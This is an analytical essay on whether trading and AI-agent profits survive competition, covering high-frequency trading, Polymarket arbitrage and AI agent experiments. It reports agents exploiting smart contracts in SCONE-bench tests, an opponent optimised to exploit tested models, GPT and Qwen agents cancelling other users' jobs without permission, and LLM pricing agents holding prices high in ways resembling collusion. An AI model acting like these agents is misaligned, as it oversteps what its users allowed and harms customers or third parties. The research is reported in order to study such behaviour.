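The research firm Tabb Group estimated that high-frequency traders' revenue from US shares fell about 85%, from $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.1 billion in 2016. Markets Media's *The End of an Era?* (2017) reports these figures and Tabb's projection of $900 million for 2017. Revenue then seems to have levelled off. Invezz's *Hedge Funds Face New Reality* (2020) gives Tabb's estimates of $5.7 billion for 2010 and $1.25 billion for 2019. It calls these figures profits, but they fit the revenue series.

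One of the pioneers, Tradebot Systems, had a similar decline. Its software once accounted for more than 5% of all trading in the stock market, and it made money on more than 3,400 trading days in a row, a streak of over 13 years. But its annual profit fell from more than $140 million in 2009 to about $30 million in 2019. Its founder, Dave Cummings, said that "every year your competitors get smarter". An eval that scored Tradebot's software on how often it ended the day in profit would have given it a nearly perfect mark for years, regardless of how much it earned.

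### Competition, fees or calm markets

High-frequency traders earn more when prices move a lot, because each sudden move can leave an outdated price for someone to trade against. Richard Repetto, an analyst at the investment bank Sandler O'Neill, blamed the decline mainly on low volatility and doubted that changes in how the market worked had caused it. In July 2017 the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to move, averaged a record low of 10.3.

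Trading volume also fell. *How high-frequency trading hit a speed bump*, a January 2018 newspaper feature by Meyer, Bullock and Rennison, explains that lower volume gives firms fewer chances to trade and lower volatility reduces what they make on each trade. If both halved, revenue would fall by three quarters. Tabb's 85% drop would require both to fall by about 61%.

Lower volatility could explain much of the decline, particularly because 2009 followed a crisis that had caused violent price swings, so almost any later year would look poor by comparison. But most of the decline had happened by 2016, before the record calm of 2017, so the argument depends on how much volatility fell between 2009 and 2016.

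Higher exchange fees are a weaker explanation for Tabb's figures, because firms pay for data and connections out of their revenue. Fees do reduce profit, and some rose a lot. Wolverine Trading complained that the New York Stock Exchange had raised its data fees by more than 700% in eight years. An exchange can charge this much partly because a firm that refuses to pay will be slower than its rivals, so competition also accounts for some of the profit lost to fees.

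Competing on speed had become expensive. Meyer and colleagues quote the former head of a trading firm on a proposal for a faster link between Chicago and Tokyo. His first choice was for nobody to build it, "because everyone is going to have to pay for it". Several large firms, including DRW, IMC and Jump Trading, eventually built one route together and shared the cost.

But speed races alone may not explain the fall in revenue. In the Chicago–New York trade that Budish and colleagues studied, faster firms closed price gaps sooner. Competition affected which firms won and how much they spent, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. Competition between market makers, however, can directly reduce their revenue by narrowing the spread they earn from investors.

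The mergers of those years fit either explanation, since weak firms leave the market both when rivals improve and when there is less to earn. Virtu, a listed trading firm, bought its rival KCG for $1.4 billion in 2017. Analysts still expected its revenue for that year to be just over $500 million, down from $714.5 million around the time it went public in 2015. CFA Institute's *What Fintech Can Learn from Decline and Reinvention of High-Frequency Trading* (2017) describes the same disagreement over whether calm markets had caused a temporary slump or competition had worn away the traders' advantage.

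Spencer Mindlin, an analyst at Aite Group, predicted that when volatility returned, few small firms would come back unless the market itself changed, because only large firms could spread the cost of technology over many assets and countries.

### Record revenue in 2025 and 2026

Volatility did return, and large firms have benefited greatly. Jane Street, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading are privately owned American firms that use automated systems to make markets and to trade with their own money. Jane Street's 2025 revenue was a Wall Street record. The firm, which has 3,500 employees, beat its nearest rival, the bank JPMorgan Chase, by 11%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026).

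| Firm | Trading revenue in 2025 | Trading revenue in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | More than $40 billion by mid-August |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | More than $15 billion by the end of September |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion | $11.4 billion from April to June alone |

Most of these figures come from unnamed people who knew the results. Anirban Sen reported the 2025 figures for Reuters in April 2026.

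In an exceptional second quarter of 2026, Citadel Securities made a record $7.3 billion in revenue, more than three times as much as a year earlier, and $3.3 billion in net income, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*. Hudson River's revenue more than quadrupled, and its net profit was $7.4 billion. Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility* links the boom to the war in Iran and large swings in technology shares.

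Citadel Securities' revenue fell to a little over $3.4 billion in the third quarter, according to 星島日報's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026). That was 29% more than a year earlier, but less than half of the previous quarter's revenue. Changes in the firm's software or its rivals' software are unlikely to explain such a large drop in three months. Market conditions probably caused most of it, which supports Repetto's view that they matter a great deal. The drop doesn't show that market conditions also caused the decline between 2009 and 2016, because competition usually takes longer than a quarter to affect a firm's income.

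### Why the two sets of figures don't join up

Tabb's estimates count only revenue from US shares, while the recent figures cover everything the three firms trade worldwide. Putting both on one chart would misleadingly suggest that high-frequency trading shrank by 85% and then grew more than fiftyfold.

Jane Street also trades bonds, options, commodities and currencies, and some of its business isn't especially fast. Sen describes a part of the firm that works like a hedge fund and holds positions for weeks or months. The firm also owns stakes in private companies, including the AI developer Anthropic. When investors value these companies more highly, Jane Street's reported trading revenue rises, even if its bots win no more races.

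Jane Street's results for July 2026 show how much these investments matter. The firm lost roughly $15 billion that month, its first monthly loss in about ten years (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). Part of the loss came from its investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI companies, and part came from bets on Asian shares. The loss exceeded Citadel Securities' revenue for all of 2025, but none of the reported causes involved being too slow.

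Industry-wide figures give a rough idea of where the growth came from. The research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich put the 2025 revenue of non-bank trading firms at $114 billion, up 45%, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). Firms made $84.3 billion of this by trading and investing their own money, up almost 60%, and $30.2 billion by market making, up 20%. Market making therefore accounts for only about $5 billion of the $35 billion increase, or one seventh.

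These categories don't separate fast trading from slow trading. Latency arbitrage could fall under a firm's trading with its own money, and market making includes trading with small investors, where a firm may not have to be the fastest. Even so, most of the recent boom probably came from activities other than the market making that Tabb tried to measure.

### Did the old strategy recover?

Firms were already looking for other lines of business when the decline was at its worst. Meyer and colleagues describe traders moving into cryptocurrencies and studying data from consumer records and social media. DRW hired a team to trade physical cargoes of petroleum products. Lynn Martin, then president of a data company that sold space on the new Tokyo route, said access to information had become more important than speed.

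Jane Street has done well from such changes. It made $16.1 billion in revenue and $10.3 billion in profit in the first three months of 2026. In a second Reuters report, Sen attributes part of this to strategies that hold positions for several minutes to several days. These strategies still depend on automated systems, but a firm that holds a position for an hour needs a better prediction rather than a lead of a millionth of a second over its rivals, and a better prediction is harder to copy than a faster cable.

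Some evidence also suggests that the faster strategies have recovered. After the July loss, the Jane Street partner Turner Batty wrote in an internal note that the firm had kept improving its short-term strategies and that this trading "seems more profitable than ever". Batty can see results that outsiders can't, but the firm was selling $14.6 billion of bonds at about the same time and had reasons to sound confident. He also mentioned that trading volumes had been strong, which may explain some of the profits.

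Virtu is a useful comparison because, as a listed company, it publishes its costs. *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that its trading income rose by 31.2% in the second quarter of 2026, while its net income fell by 2.7%. Operating expenses rose by almost 30%, so the company kept about 24% of its revenue as net income, compared with 29% a year earlier. Its trading income alone would therefore have overstated how well its owners were doing.

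Hudson River kept 65% of its revenue as net profit in the same quarter, and Citadel Securities kept 45%. Private firms may treat tax and their owners' pay differently, so the gap with Virtu is hard to interpret exactly. But all three firms traded in the same turbulent markets, and only two of them made much more profit. A boom in revenue doesn't necessarily benefit the owners of every capable trading system.

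The leaders' profits may also attract more spending. Hudson River expects its computing capacity to increase dramatically in 2027, and its rivals are investing heavily in AI. If they all make similar improvements, they could repeat the speed race with more expensive computers. Mindlin's prediction has been fairly accurate so far, since these three firms made more than half of the industry's revenue in 2025, although Jane Street's investments inflate that share.

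### A new rival in India's options market

Trading firms almost never reveal what a single strategy earns, but a 2024 lawsuit gave outsiders a brief look at one. Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium Management and two traders who had left to join it, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, accusing them of taking a secret strategy for trading options in India. In its *Amended Complaint* (2024), Jane Street said that it had started the research in 2018 and that the team had grown from five people to about 25. It argued that a competitor using the strategy would "quickly reduce or entirely eliminate" Jane Street's ability to profit from it.

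Jane Street said its profits from the strategy fell by 50% in March 2024, shortly after the traders moved, and that only a competitor using the same strategy could explain the drop. It estimated it had lost more than $150 million in February and March. Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024) reports Schadewald's reply that he and Spottiswood had made only about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April and couldn't have caused such a loss.

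His reply is weaker than it looks, because a rival can reduce a firm's profit by far more than the rival itself earns. Suppose only one firm notices that an option worth $100 is selling for $90. It can buy the option and make about $10. If a second firm notices too, the two may bid the price up to $99. The buyer then makes only $1, and the seller gets the other $9. So Jane Street could have lost a lot of profit to competition from Millennium even though Millennium earned little.

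The defendants gave other reasons to doubt Jane Street's explanation. Schadewald said the firm took extreme risks that could produce large losses when the market moved sharply. The defendants also said that Jane Street's India options team had record results in the months after the two traders left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024). If it did, the effect of competition was temporary, something else caused the bad month, or the team made up the loss with other trades. The two sides settled on undisclosed terms in December 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street-Millennium Trade Secrets Fight Ends in Settlement* (2024), so no trial tested either account.

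Some of Jane Street's high profits in India may also have come from market manipulation. In July 2025 the country's market regulator calculated that the firm had gained about $4.3 billion there between January 2023 and March 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The regulator restricted the firm's trading over the alleged manipulation, which Jane Street denied. If the regulator is right, some of this money shouldn't count as the reward for a better trading strategy.

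### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Prediction markets are younger than high-frequency trading, and bots in them may be at an earlier stage of the same process. On Polymarket, people trade Yes and No shares on questions about future events, such as whether a basketball team will win. One share will pay $1 and the other nothing, so a trader who holds both is certain to receive $1. If Yes costs 48 cents and No costs 49 cents, a bot can buy the pair for 97 cents and make 3 cents before costs. If traders offer more than $1 in total for the two shares, the bot can create a pair for $1 and sell both.

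In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo and three colleagues (2025) searched 86 million bets made between April 2024 and April 2025 for trades like these and for similar ones across related questions. Traders made almost $40 million from arbitrage, according to DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to 'bot-like' bettors*. Most opportunities returned between 1% and 5%. In one extreme case, a trader bought Yes and No shares for less than 2 cents each and made almost $59,000.

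The three most successful accounts made $4.2 million from about 10,200 bets, or about $410 per bet. They took about a tenth of the total, a far smaller share than the three leading searchers took in arbitrage between Ethereum and centralized exchanges. This suggests that many competitors could still profit on Polymarket. However, the accounts' owners had to pay for software and servers out of their winnings, and the year included the 2024 US presidential election, which was unusually profitable for arbitrage.

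*An Empirical Analysis of Arbitrage and Insider Trading on Polymarket NBA Markets* (Yang, 2026) examined the offers available at each moment instead of completed trades. When prices within a single basketball market allowed an arbitrage, the opportunity typically disappeared in 3.6 seconds. That is too short for most people to notice the opportunity and buy both shares, but much longer than the millionths of a second that decide races between high-frequency traders.

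*Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) examined more than 75 million snapshots of offers in 3,042 markets. It found only seven usable arbitrage opportunities during games, counting only those with at least $10 available at the best prices. Yang also found arbitrage between related markets, such as those on which team will win and by how many points, but few shares were available at profitable prices.

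The studies don't show that bots had competed away the $40 million by 2026. Saguillo and his colleagues measured profits that traders had made in many kinds of market, of which politics was the most profitable, while the basketball studies measured opportunities that remained open in a single sport. A bot could make money by closing a price gap between two snapshots, and the basketball data would show no sign of it. Trading in Polymarket's basketball markets also grew from $51 million in 2024, when they had just opened, to $890 million in 2025, so a bot could earn less on each dollar traded and still make more in total.

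Trading on private information may stay profitable for longer than simple arithmetic on public prices. Yang trained a model to flag unusual trading that might come from insiders, such as people who learn of an injury before the public does. The most unusual 1% captured 11.7% of the profits. This doesn't prove that these traders had inside information, but if they did, a bot that only compares two public prices couldn't have competed with them.

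### How to separate the explanations

A better test would track one strategy's profit after costs, comparing days when the market was equally volatile. A successful investment can keep total profit high while the strategy fails, revenue can rise while costs rise faster, and average profit can change just because there are more calm days.

Suppose a bot makes $100,000 on a volatile day and $20,000 on a calm one. If 80% of the days in one year are volatile, it makes $84,000 a day on average. If only 10% are volatile a few years later, the average falls to $28,000. The bot's income has dropped by two thirds, even though it still earns the same amount on each kind of day. If competition were responsible, the bot would earn less on both.

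Cost data would help explain a fall in trading profits. If a strategy brought in as much as before on equally volatile days but its owner kept less, spending on fees, equipment or pay must have risen. If the strategy brought in less on such days, better rivals would be a likely cause, provided trading volume and exchange rules were also similar. A fair test would also include strategies that firms abandoned.

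Trading firms already have these records, and regulators could ask for them. Regulators could start with the kind of exchange messages that revealed speed races in London in 2015. Counting the races in recent messages, and comparing days of similar volatility, would show whether there is still as much to win. Regulators would also need the accounts for each strategy to see what firms now spend competing for it.

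## Whether agents tested alone earn as much against rivals

Most evals measure how capable agents are without rivals. Trading records show what bots earned against rivals, but not how capable the bots were. A few recent studies come closer to measuring both. One scores agents in dollars, and others make agents bargain, bid or share resources with each other.

### An eval scored in stolen money

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and moves it according to fixed rules. A flaw in the program may let someone take the money. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues in research programmes run by Anthropic and MATS published SCONE-bench, an evaluation built from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025.

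For each contract, the researchers made a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at the time of the real theft. An agent then had an hour to find the flaw and take the money from the copy. Its score was the amount it took, converted into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the theft.

Ten models made eight attempts at each of the 405 contracts. Together they exploited 207 and took $550.1 million. Some models' training data may have included accounts of these thefts, so the researchers separately examined the 34 contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these and took at most $4.6 million.

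The researchers then tried contracts with no known flaw. They started with 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain between April and October 2025 and kept the 2,849 that issued a standard kind of token, had traded recently, had public code and had at least $1,000 available for trading. GPT-5 found two flaws worth $3,694 in total. Running it cost $3,476, so the profit was $218.

### Why $4.6 million became $3,694

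The table compares the two tests. The averages are calculated from the published totals.

| | Thefts after the training cutoffs | Contracts with no known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts tested | 34 | 2,849 |
| Contracts exploited | 19 (56%) | 2 (0.07%) |
| Average taken per success | $242,000 | $1,847 |
| Average taken per contract tested | $135,000 | $1.30 |

The agents took about 100,000 times as much per contract in the first test because they succeeded about 800 times as often and each success was worth about 130 times as much.

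The success rates differ mainly because every contract in the benchmark had a flaw that somebody had already exploited. Xiao and colleagues themselves warn that nobody can work out an attacker's profit from such a selection. The first test also combined three models with eight attempts each, while the second counted a single attempt per model.

The difference in value comes partly from two thefts that account for 92% of the $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million from 13 contracts, about $3.5 million of it from one contract. The other 17 successes averaged about $22,000, still 12 times the average for the two new flaws. Most of the remaining difference comes from how much money the contracts held. Xiao and colleagues found that the complexity of a contract's code was almost unrelated to the amount an attacker could take. One of the new flaws was worth about $2,500 in October but would have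 been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available.

Rivals may also have lowered the results in the second test. In the benchmark, the agent had each contract to itself, although in reality someone else had taken the money. In the second test, other people could already have found the larger and easier flaws, which would reduce both the success rate and the value of the remaining flaws.

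Other people also found the two flaws that the agents found. Four days after the discovery, a stranger exploited one and took about $1,000. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money exposed by the other, an anonymous person rescued it and returned it to its owners. Two cases are too few to show how often a rival acts first, and the study doesn't separate the effect of rivals from the other causes.

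A single rival could remove the profit. Sonnet 4.5 found the same two flaws as GPT-5. If two owners had each run GPT-5 and each had reached one flaw first, each would have taken $1,847 on average and paid $3,476, losing $1,629.

Cheaper models would help a lone owner much more than a group of rivals. The number of tokens, or units of text, that Claude models needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations. If GPT-5's costs fell as much, a lone owner would make about $2,660 from the same two flaws. But up to three owners could then search without losing money, and if all three did, each would make less than $200.

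Earning this money creates no social value, since every dollar an attacker takes belonged to somebody else. The same skill can create value if the people who run a contract use it to fix the flaw.

### Larger totals in 2026

Newer models take much more money in tests of this kind. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) ran an updated SCONE-bench with 12 thefts reported since the start of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model.

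*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 past thefts for a similar test. GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million at a cost of $2.39 per case, or about $480 in total. A real attacker could not expect the same return, because the researchers had told the agent which contract had a flaw, what kind of flaw it was and which part of the program contained it.

The total also depends heavily on a few large cases. GPT-5.5 took more than twice as much as the older GPT-5.4, which took $25.3 million. But on average, GPT-5.5 recovered 44% of what the real attacker had made from each theft and GPT-5.4 recovered 43%, which suggests that the two models were almost equally good.

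Neither follow-up put two agents on the same contract. The benchmarks therefore show rapid growth in what an agent can take without competition, but not how much of that increase its owner would keep against rivals.

### When some people have a better agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison because it gave some people a better agent than others. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings, such as a snowboard, with a budget of $100 per person. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what price. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting the employees.

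Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Haiku 4.5. People exchanged real goods according to the results of one all-Opus market, but they didn't learn which market was real until they had answered a survey.

Anthropic compared prices for the same items across the markets and estimated that a seller with Opus, the better agent, got $2.68 more per item than a seller with Haiku, and that a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large, since the median item sold for $12. The estimates may be slightly too high if Opus agents were also better at choosing what to trade.

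All of this price advantage came from the other side of the deal, since every extra dollar the seller receives is a dollar the buyer pays. Someone who sells three items and buys three would gain about $15 by switching from Haiku to Opus if nobody else switched. If everyone switches, the seller's and buyer's advantages almost cancel, and each item sells for about 23 cents more. This trader gains that amount on three sales and loses it on three purchases. When everyone upgrades, the average person gains nothing on price.

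This calculation assumes that the effects of the seller's and the buyer's models add together. Anthropic didn't run a market in which everyone had Haiku, so there is no direct check. In the raw averages, Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18, while Opus buyers paid them $18.63. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimate for identical items, which suggests that the two groups bought different things.

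Opus users also made about two more deals each than Haiku users in the mixed markets. These extra deals could be a real gain, because a sale usually leaves both people better off. But the Opus agents might only have reached buyers and sellers before the Haiku agents did, in which case giving everyone Opus wouldn't raise the total number of deals.

The two all-Opus markets produced 418 deals, 15% more than the 364 in the two mixed markets. This suggests that better agents created some new trades, but the evidence is weak because the number of deals varied so much between markets with the same models. One all-Opus market had 186 deals and the other had 232, a difference of 46, while all-Opus markets averaged only 27 more deals than mixed ones.

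People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice that it was getting them worse prices. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. If customers can't tell the difference, they have little reason to pay for a better agent.

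### An opponent that studies the agent

The agents in Project Deal met in a friendly market among colleagues. By contrast, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) studied opponents that prepare for one particular agent in *Profit is the Red Team*. They tested six models in four simple economic games, always against GPT-5.2.

The opponent first played with ordinary instructions. An automated search then tried many variations of those instructions, kept the ones that earned the opponent the most against the model under test, and varied them again. The search used no information except the opponent's profit, and the tested model stayed the same throughout. Each result is an average over 20 games.

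In one game, two players must agree how to split 100 points. Agreeing takes 30 points from each player, which leaves 40 points of profit to share. If they fail to agree, both get zero. Before the search, all six models looked about equally good because the opponent made between 20 and 22 points against each of them, roughly half the available profit.

After the search, it made between 39 and 65. Any amount above 40 means the other player accepted a loss when it could have refused and received zero. A test against the original opponent would therefore have rated the six models as equal, although some were far easier to exploit than others.

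Only one of the four games, an auction, has rivals competing for the same prize. Two bidders each value an item at 30 points. They can exchange messages before making secret bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. The table shows how much profit the opponent made against each model.

| Model | Opponent's profit before the search | Opponent's profit after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 4.45 | 27.35 |
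| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.80 | 24.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.62 | 16.80 |
| GLM-4.6 | 9.15 | 27.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.20 | 29.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.49 | 20.49 |

Kimi-K2 gave away the least before the search but only the fourth least after it, while Qwen3-32B moved from last place to second. Each figure comes from 20 games, so some of the changes in rank could be luck, but the increase in the opponent's profit is much too consistent to be explained that way.

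When both sides used GPT-5.2, an opponent that had prepared for its rival more than doubled its profit. An owner can get ahead this way without a more capable model. The auction results also differ from the earlier theory, in which two equal bidders push the price up to the full value of the prize. Against Kimi-K2, the prepared opponent usually paid very little, so the seller lost most of the benefit that competition should have brought.

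The models could also learn to defend themselves. The researchers showed each one its worst games, had it write a short list of rules, and added them to its instructions. In the game with 100 points, the models had lost between 2 and 25 points on average, but with the rules they made between 2 and 9.

That test used the same opponent as before. Wang and colleagues report early signs that most of the improved models also held up when the opponent searched again, though some needed more rounds of training. In a real market, both sides could keep paying for new rounds of preparation just to keep up with each other, as trading firms do for speed.

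### One agent for everyone or one each

The opponent's higher profit in these games mostly came at someone else's expense. Separate agents can also reduce the total. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group of users with a team in which each user had their own agent, using the same models in both arrangements.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted computing jobs done overnight, but their shared budget was too small to run every job. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result. A single Claude Opus 5 agent scored 64%, while separate Opus 5 agents that could message each other scored 30%. For the smaller Sonnet 5, the scores were 32% and 12%. When the separate agents couldn't exchange messages, they scored 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

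A single agent using the same model did far better than the teams, so weak models don't explain the teams' failure. The teams failed partly because many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did something with the shared budget fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run on average, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had a higher total score. An owner whose agent didn't interfere could therefore do worse than one whose agent did, even while the group as a whole did better.

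The loss from using separate agents was smaller in another setting, where four programmers wanted to add changes to shared software before a deadline that only some of them could meet. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for a single agent. Clear rules could remove this loss, as the team reached 97% when the researchers told it which changes mattered most and had a leader drop the least important one.

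Rules work well here because the users' wishes only partly conflict, and someone can rank the jobs by importance. Two owners who both want the same $100 have no such ranking to follow. The scores also measure the group's results, so Paliskara and colleagues can show that separate agents waste some of the available value, but not whether an owner who paid for a better agent would recover the money.

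### Raising one agent's capability, then everyone's

A direct test would run the same market with three different line-ups. In the first, every owner has an older model. In the second, one owner gets a newer model. In the third, they all get it. The researchers would also run each model alone, as in an ordinary eval. They could then compare three numbers:

- how much more the newer model earns when it has no rivals
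- how much an owner gains by being the only one to upgrade
- how much the average owner gains when everyone upgrades

In the earlier example of two agents bidding for a $100 prize, raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 90% would increase its expected earnings by $40 if it were tested alone, and by $20 if it competed against a rival still at 50%. If both agents improved, each would earn $16 less than before. If the agents were repairing different shops' websites instead, the gain would be about the same in all three cases. Dividing the change in earnings when both improve by the gain when tested alone would give the share of the predicted gain that remains under competition.

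Arbitrage on a private copy of a blockchain would be a suitable task. Researchers could replay the same price gaps for each line-up of agents, and the agents could bid for a place in the block as searchers do. Each owner would pay for computing and failed attempts. The researchers would also record payments to validators and the agents' computing use, to distinguish money transferred to validators from resources wasted.

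Outcomes depend on how many agents can succeed at once, as well as on how many compete. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, compared simple and more sophisticated populations of seven agents that shared a limited resource. The sophisticated populations overloaded the resource more often than the simple ones when fewer than about half the agents could use it at once, and less often when more could.

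This is weak evidence about today's agents. The language models in the study were tiny, and Johnson set the simplest agents to use the resource at exactly the right average rate. Agents also scored a win for staying away when the resource was overloaded, so a high win rate didn't mean they had obtained anything. But it is a good reason to repeat the three line-ups, once with many prizes and once with few.

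Researchers should also vary how similar the agents are. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When they added a warning that others might follow the same travel tip, most agents took one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Testing a market of identical agents might therefore mislead researchers about markets in which owners use several different models.

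The agents should play many rounds and have time to study each other, because the models in the bargaining games looked equally good until the opponent had prepared. Contests between models, such as Vending-Bench Arena, can show which model earns the most, but we can't tell from a ranking whether all the owners would gain if every model improved.

Such an experiment would need roughly 20 markets of each kind to reliably detect a 15% difference in the number of deals, if other markets vary as much as the two all-Opus markets in Project Deal. That could be expensive with the best models. Paliskara and colleagues used about 3.4 billion tokens to run Opus 5 teams once through 74 scenarios. Smaller models would be much cheaper, and Anthropic could start by repeating Project Deal with some markets in which everyone has Haiku.

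## Whether rival pricing agents compete or collude

In the earlier example, the price of a set of accounts fell from $100 to about $20 once all the accounting firms had rented the same agent, and customers got the gain. That happens only if the firms keep undercutting each other. If their agents all hold the price near $100, each firm keeps about $80 per job, its customers save nothing, and a company that could pay only $50 still goes without accounts.

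Rivals collude when they keep prices high together instead of competing. Sometimes they make an agreement, which is usually illegal. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects a price cut to start a price war. Either way, the agents' owners would keep their profits at their customers' expense.

### Two sellers and one price

In Bertrand competition, sellers set their prices at the same time. If their goods are identical, customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Suppose two kiosks sell the same bottled water, which costs them $1 a bottle, to 100 customers a day who would each pay up to $3. If both charge $3, each sells 50 bottles and makes $100. If one drops its price to $2.99, it sells all 100 and makes $199. The other then drops to $2.98, and so on until the price is about $1 and neither makes a profit.

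But the kiosks compete again the next day. The first to cut its price earns an extra $99 once, then earns $100 less on every later day if the price collapses. A seller that expects its rival to react quickly may do better by staying at $3. As Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) explain in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, economic theory shows that competition and collusion are both possible but doesn't predict which one a particular pair of agents will reach.

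### High prices for identical goods

Bichler and colleagues tested agents in a market much like the kiosk market. In the figures the agents saw, each item cost €2 and customers would pay up to €7.20. The cheapest seller got all 1,000 sales in each period, and sellers that tied for cheapest shared them. Most of the agents ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

Some agents, called detailed agents here, saw a list of the last 100 periods, including their rival's prices, and set a new price every period. When two of them competed, customers kept only 15% of the €5.20 difference between the cost and the most customers would pay. That implies an average price of about €6.40.

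Other agents, called summary agents here, saw only a table of how well each of their own prices had done. They chose a mix of prices and updated it every 25 or 50 periods. When two summary agents competed, customers kept 95% of the €5.20, so the price was close to cost. The researchers ran the detailed pair five times and each version of the summary pair ten times.

The prompt alone doesn't explain the difference. The detailed agents had instructions to maximize long-run profit and avoid undermining it. The summary agents that updated every 50 periods had the same instructions and those that updated every 25 had neutral ones, but both ended up pricing near cost.

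To find out which features of the detailed agents affected prices, the researchers changed one at a time in a market where the two products differed slightly. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level, as did replacing the full history with a summary. Making both changes lowered prices further. A shorter history did not lower prices. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each version was run only five times and the results varied widely between runs.

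The agents' written notes suggest why seeing the rival matters. Detailed agents sometimes rejected a profitable price cut because they expected the rival to lower its prices in response, the same reasoning that could keep the kiosks at $3. But the notes may not reflect what determined the price.

### When different agents meet

A seller can gain from adopting an agent even if prices stay low. Over 2,000 periods against four older kinds of learning software, a summary agent took 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit, mainly by undercutting rivals that were slower to adapt. If those rivals then adopt agents too, the result depends partly on how each owner sets up its agent.

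In one run, a detailed agent competed with a summary agent that could also see its rival's prices and updated every period. After about 45 periods of low, unstable prices, both moved to around €7.20. The summary agent then undercut its rival by 26 cents about a third of the time and took all the sales in those periods. It earned 66% of the profit over the last 100 periods, and the detailed agent never cut its own price in response. When the summary agent couldn't see its rival's prices, the average price fell to about €5.20, but the summary agent still earned 71% of the profit.

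More sellers didn't always bring lower prices. One detailed agent and two summary agents drove the price down to between €2.24 and €2.36. But four detailed agents all settled at €7.20 and shared the profit equally. Each result comes from a single run, so another run with the same agents could end differently.

A rival that keeps undercutting can end high prices. One older program that uses its rival's past prices stayed one or two price steps below a detailed agent and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the agent stopped pricing high and both prices fell to about €3.80.

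### Producing less to raise the price

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and their total output determines the price. At the competitive equilibrium, no firm can earn more by changing only its own output. With few firms, the equilibrium price is above cost, so they make some profit without colluding.

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had GPT-4 manage five simulated firms with initial market shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. In all three runs of 300 periods, the four largest firms produced less than their equilibrium output, and average prices were 12% to 32% above the equilibrium. Every firm earned at least its equilibrium profit. The smallest produced more than its equilibrium output and earned over twice its equilibrium profit, because it benefited from the high price and was too small to lower it much.

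The effect was larger with two equal firms. Across nine runs, average prices ranged from about 10% to more than 80% above the equilibrium, and output sometimes fell to half the equilibrium level.

This market works like Tullock's contest, with output in place of effort. Deshpande and Jacobson assume that customers spend the same total amount at any price, so a firm with a third of the output receives a third of a fixed sum. In the two-firm market, customers spend $300, if the units are dollars. At equilibrium, each firm receives $150, spends $75 to produce 150 units and $15 on investment, and makes a profit of $60.

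If both firms halve their output, each still receives $150 but spends only $37.50 on production. Each then makes $97.50, and customers get half as much for the same money. One firm could make about $110 by raising its output to 137 units while the other stayed at 75. In Tullock's model, that incentive brings both firms back to the equilibrium, but the GPT-4 agents often did not act on it.

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents could find the equilibrium. GPT-4 reached it in all three runs against software that always chose the most profitable response to the previous period. This is fairly good evidence that the agents weren't simply bad at the game, though it doesn't show that they intended to collude. Two learning agents also make the market less predictable for each other.

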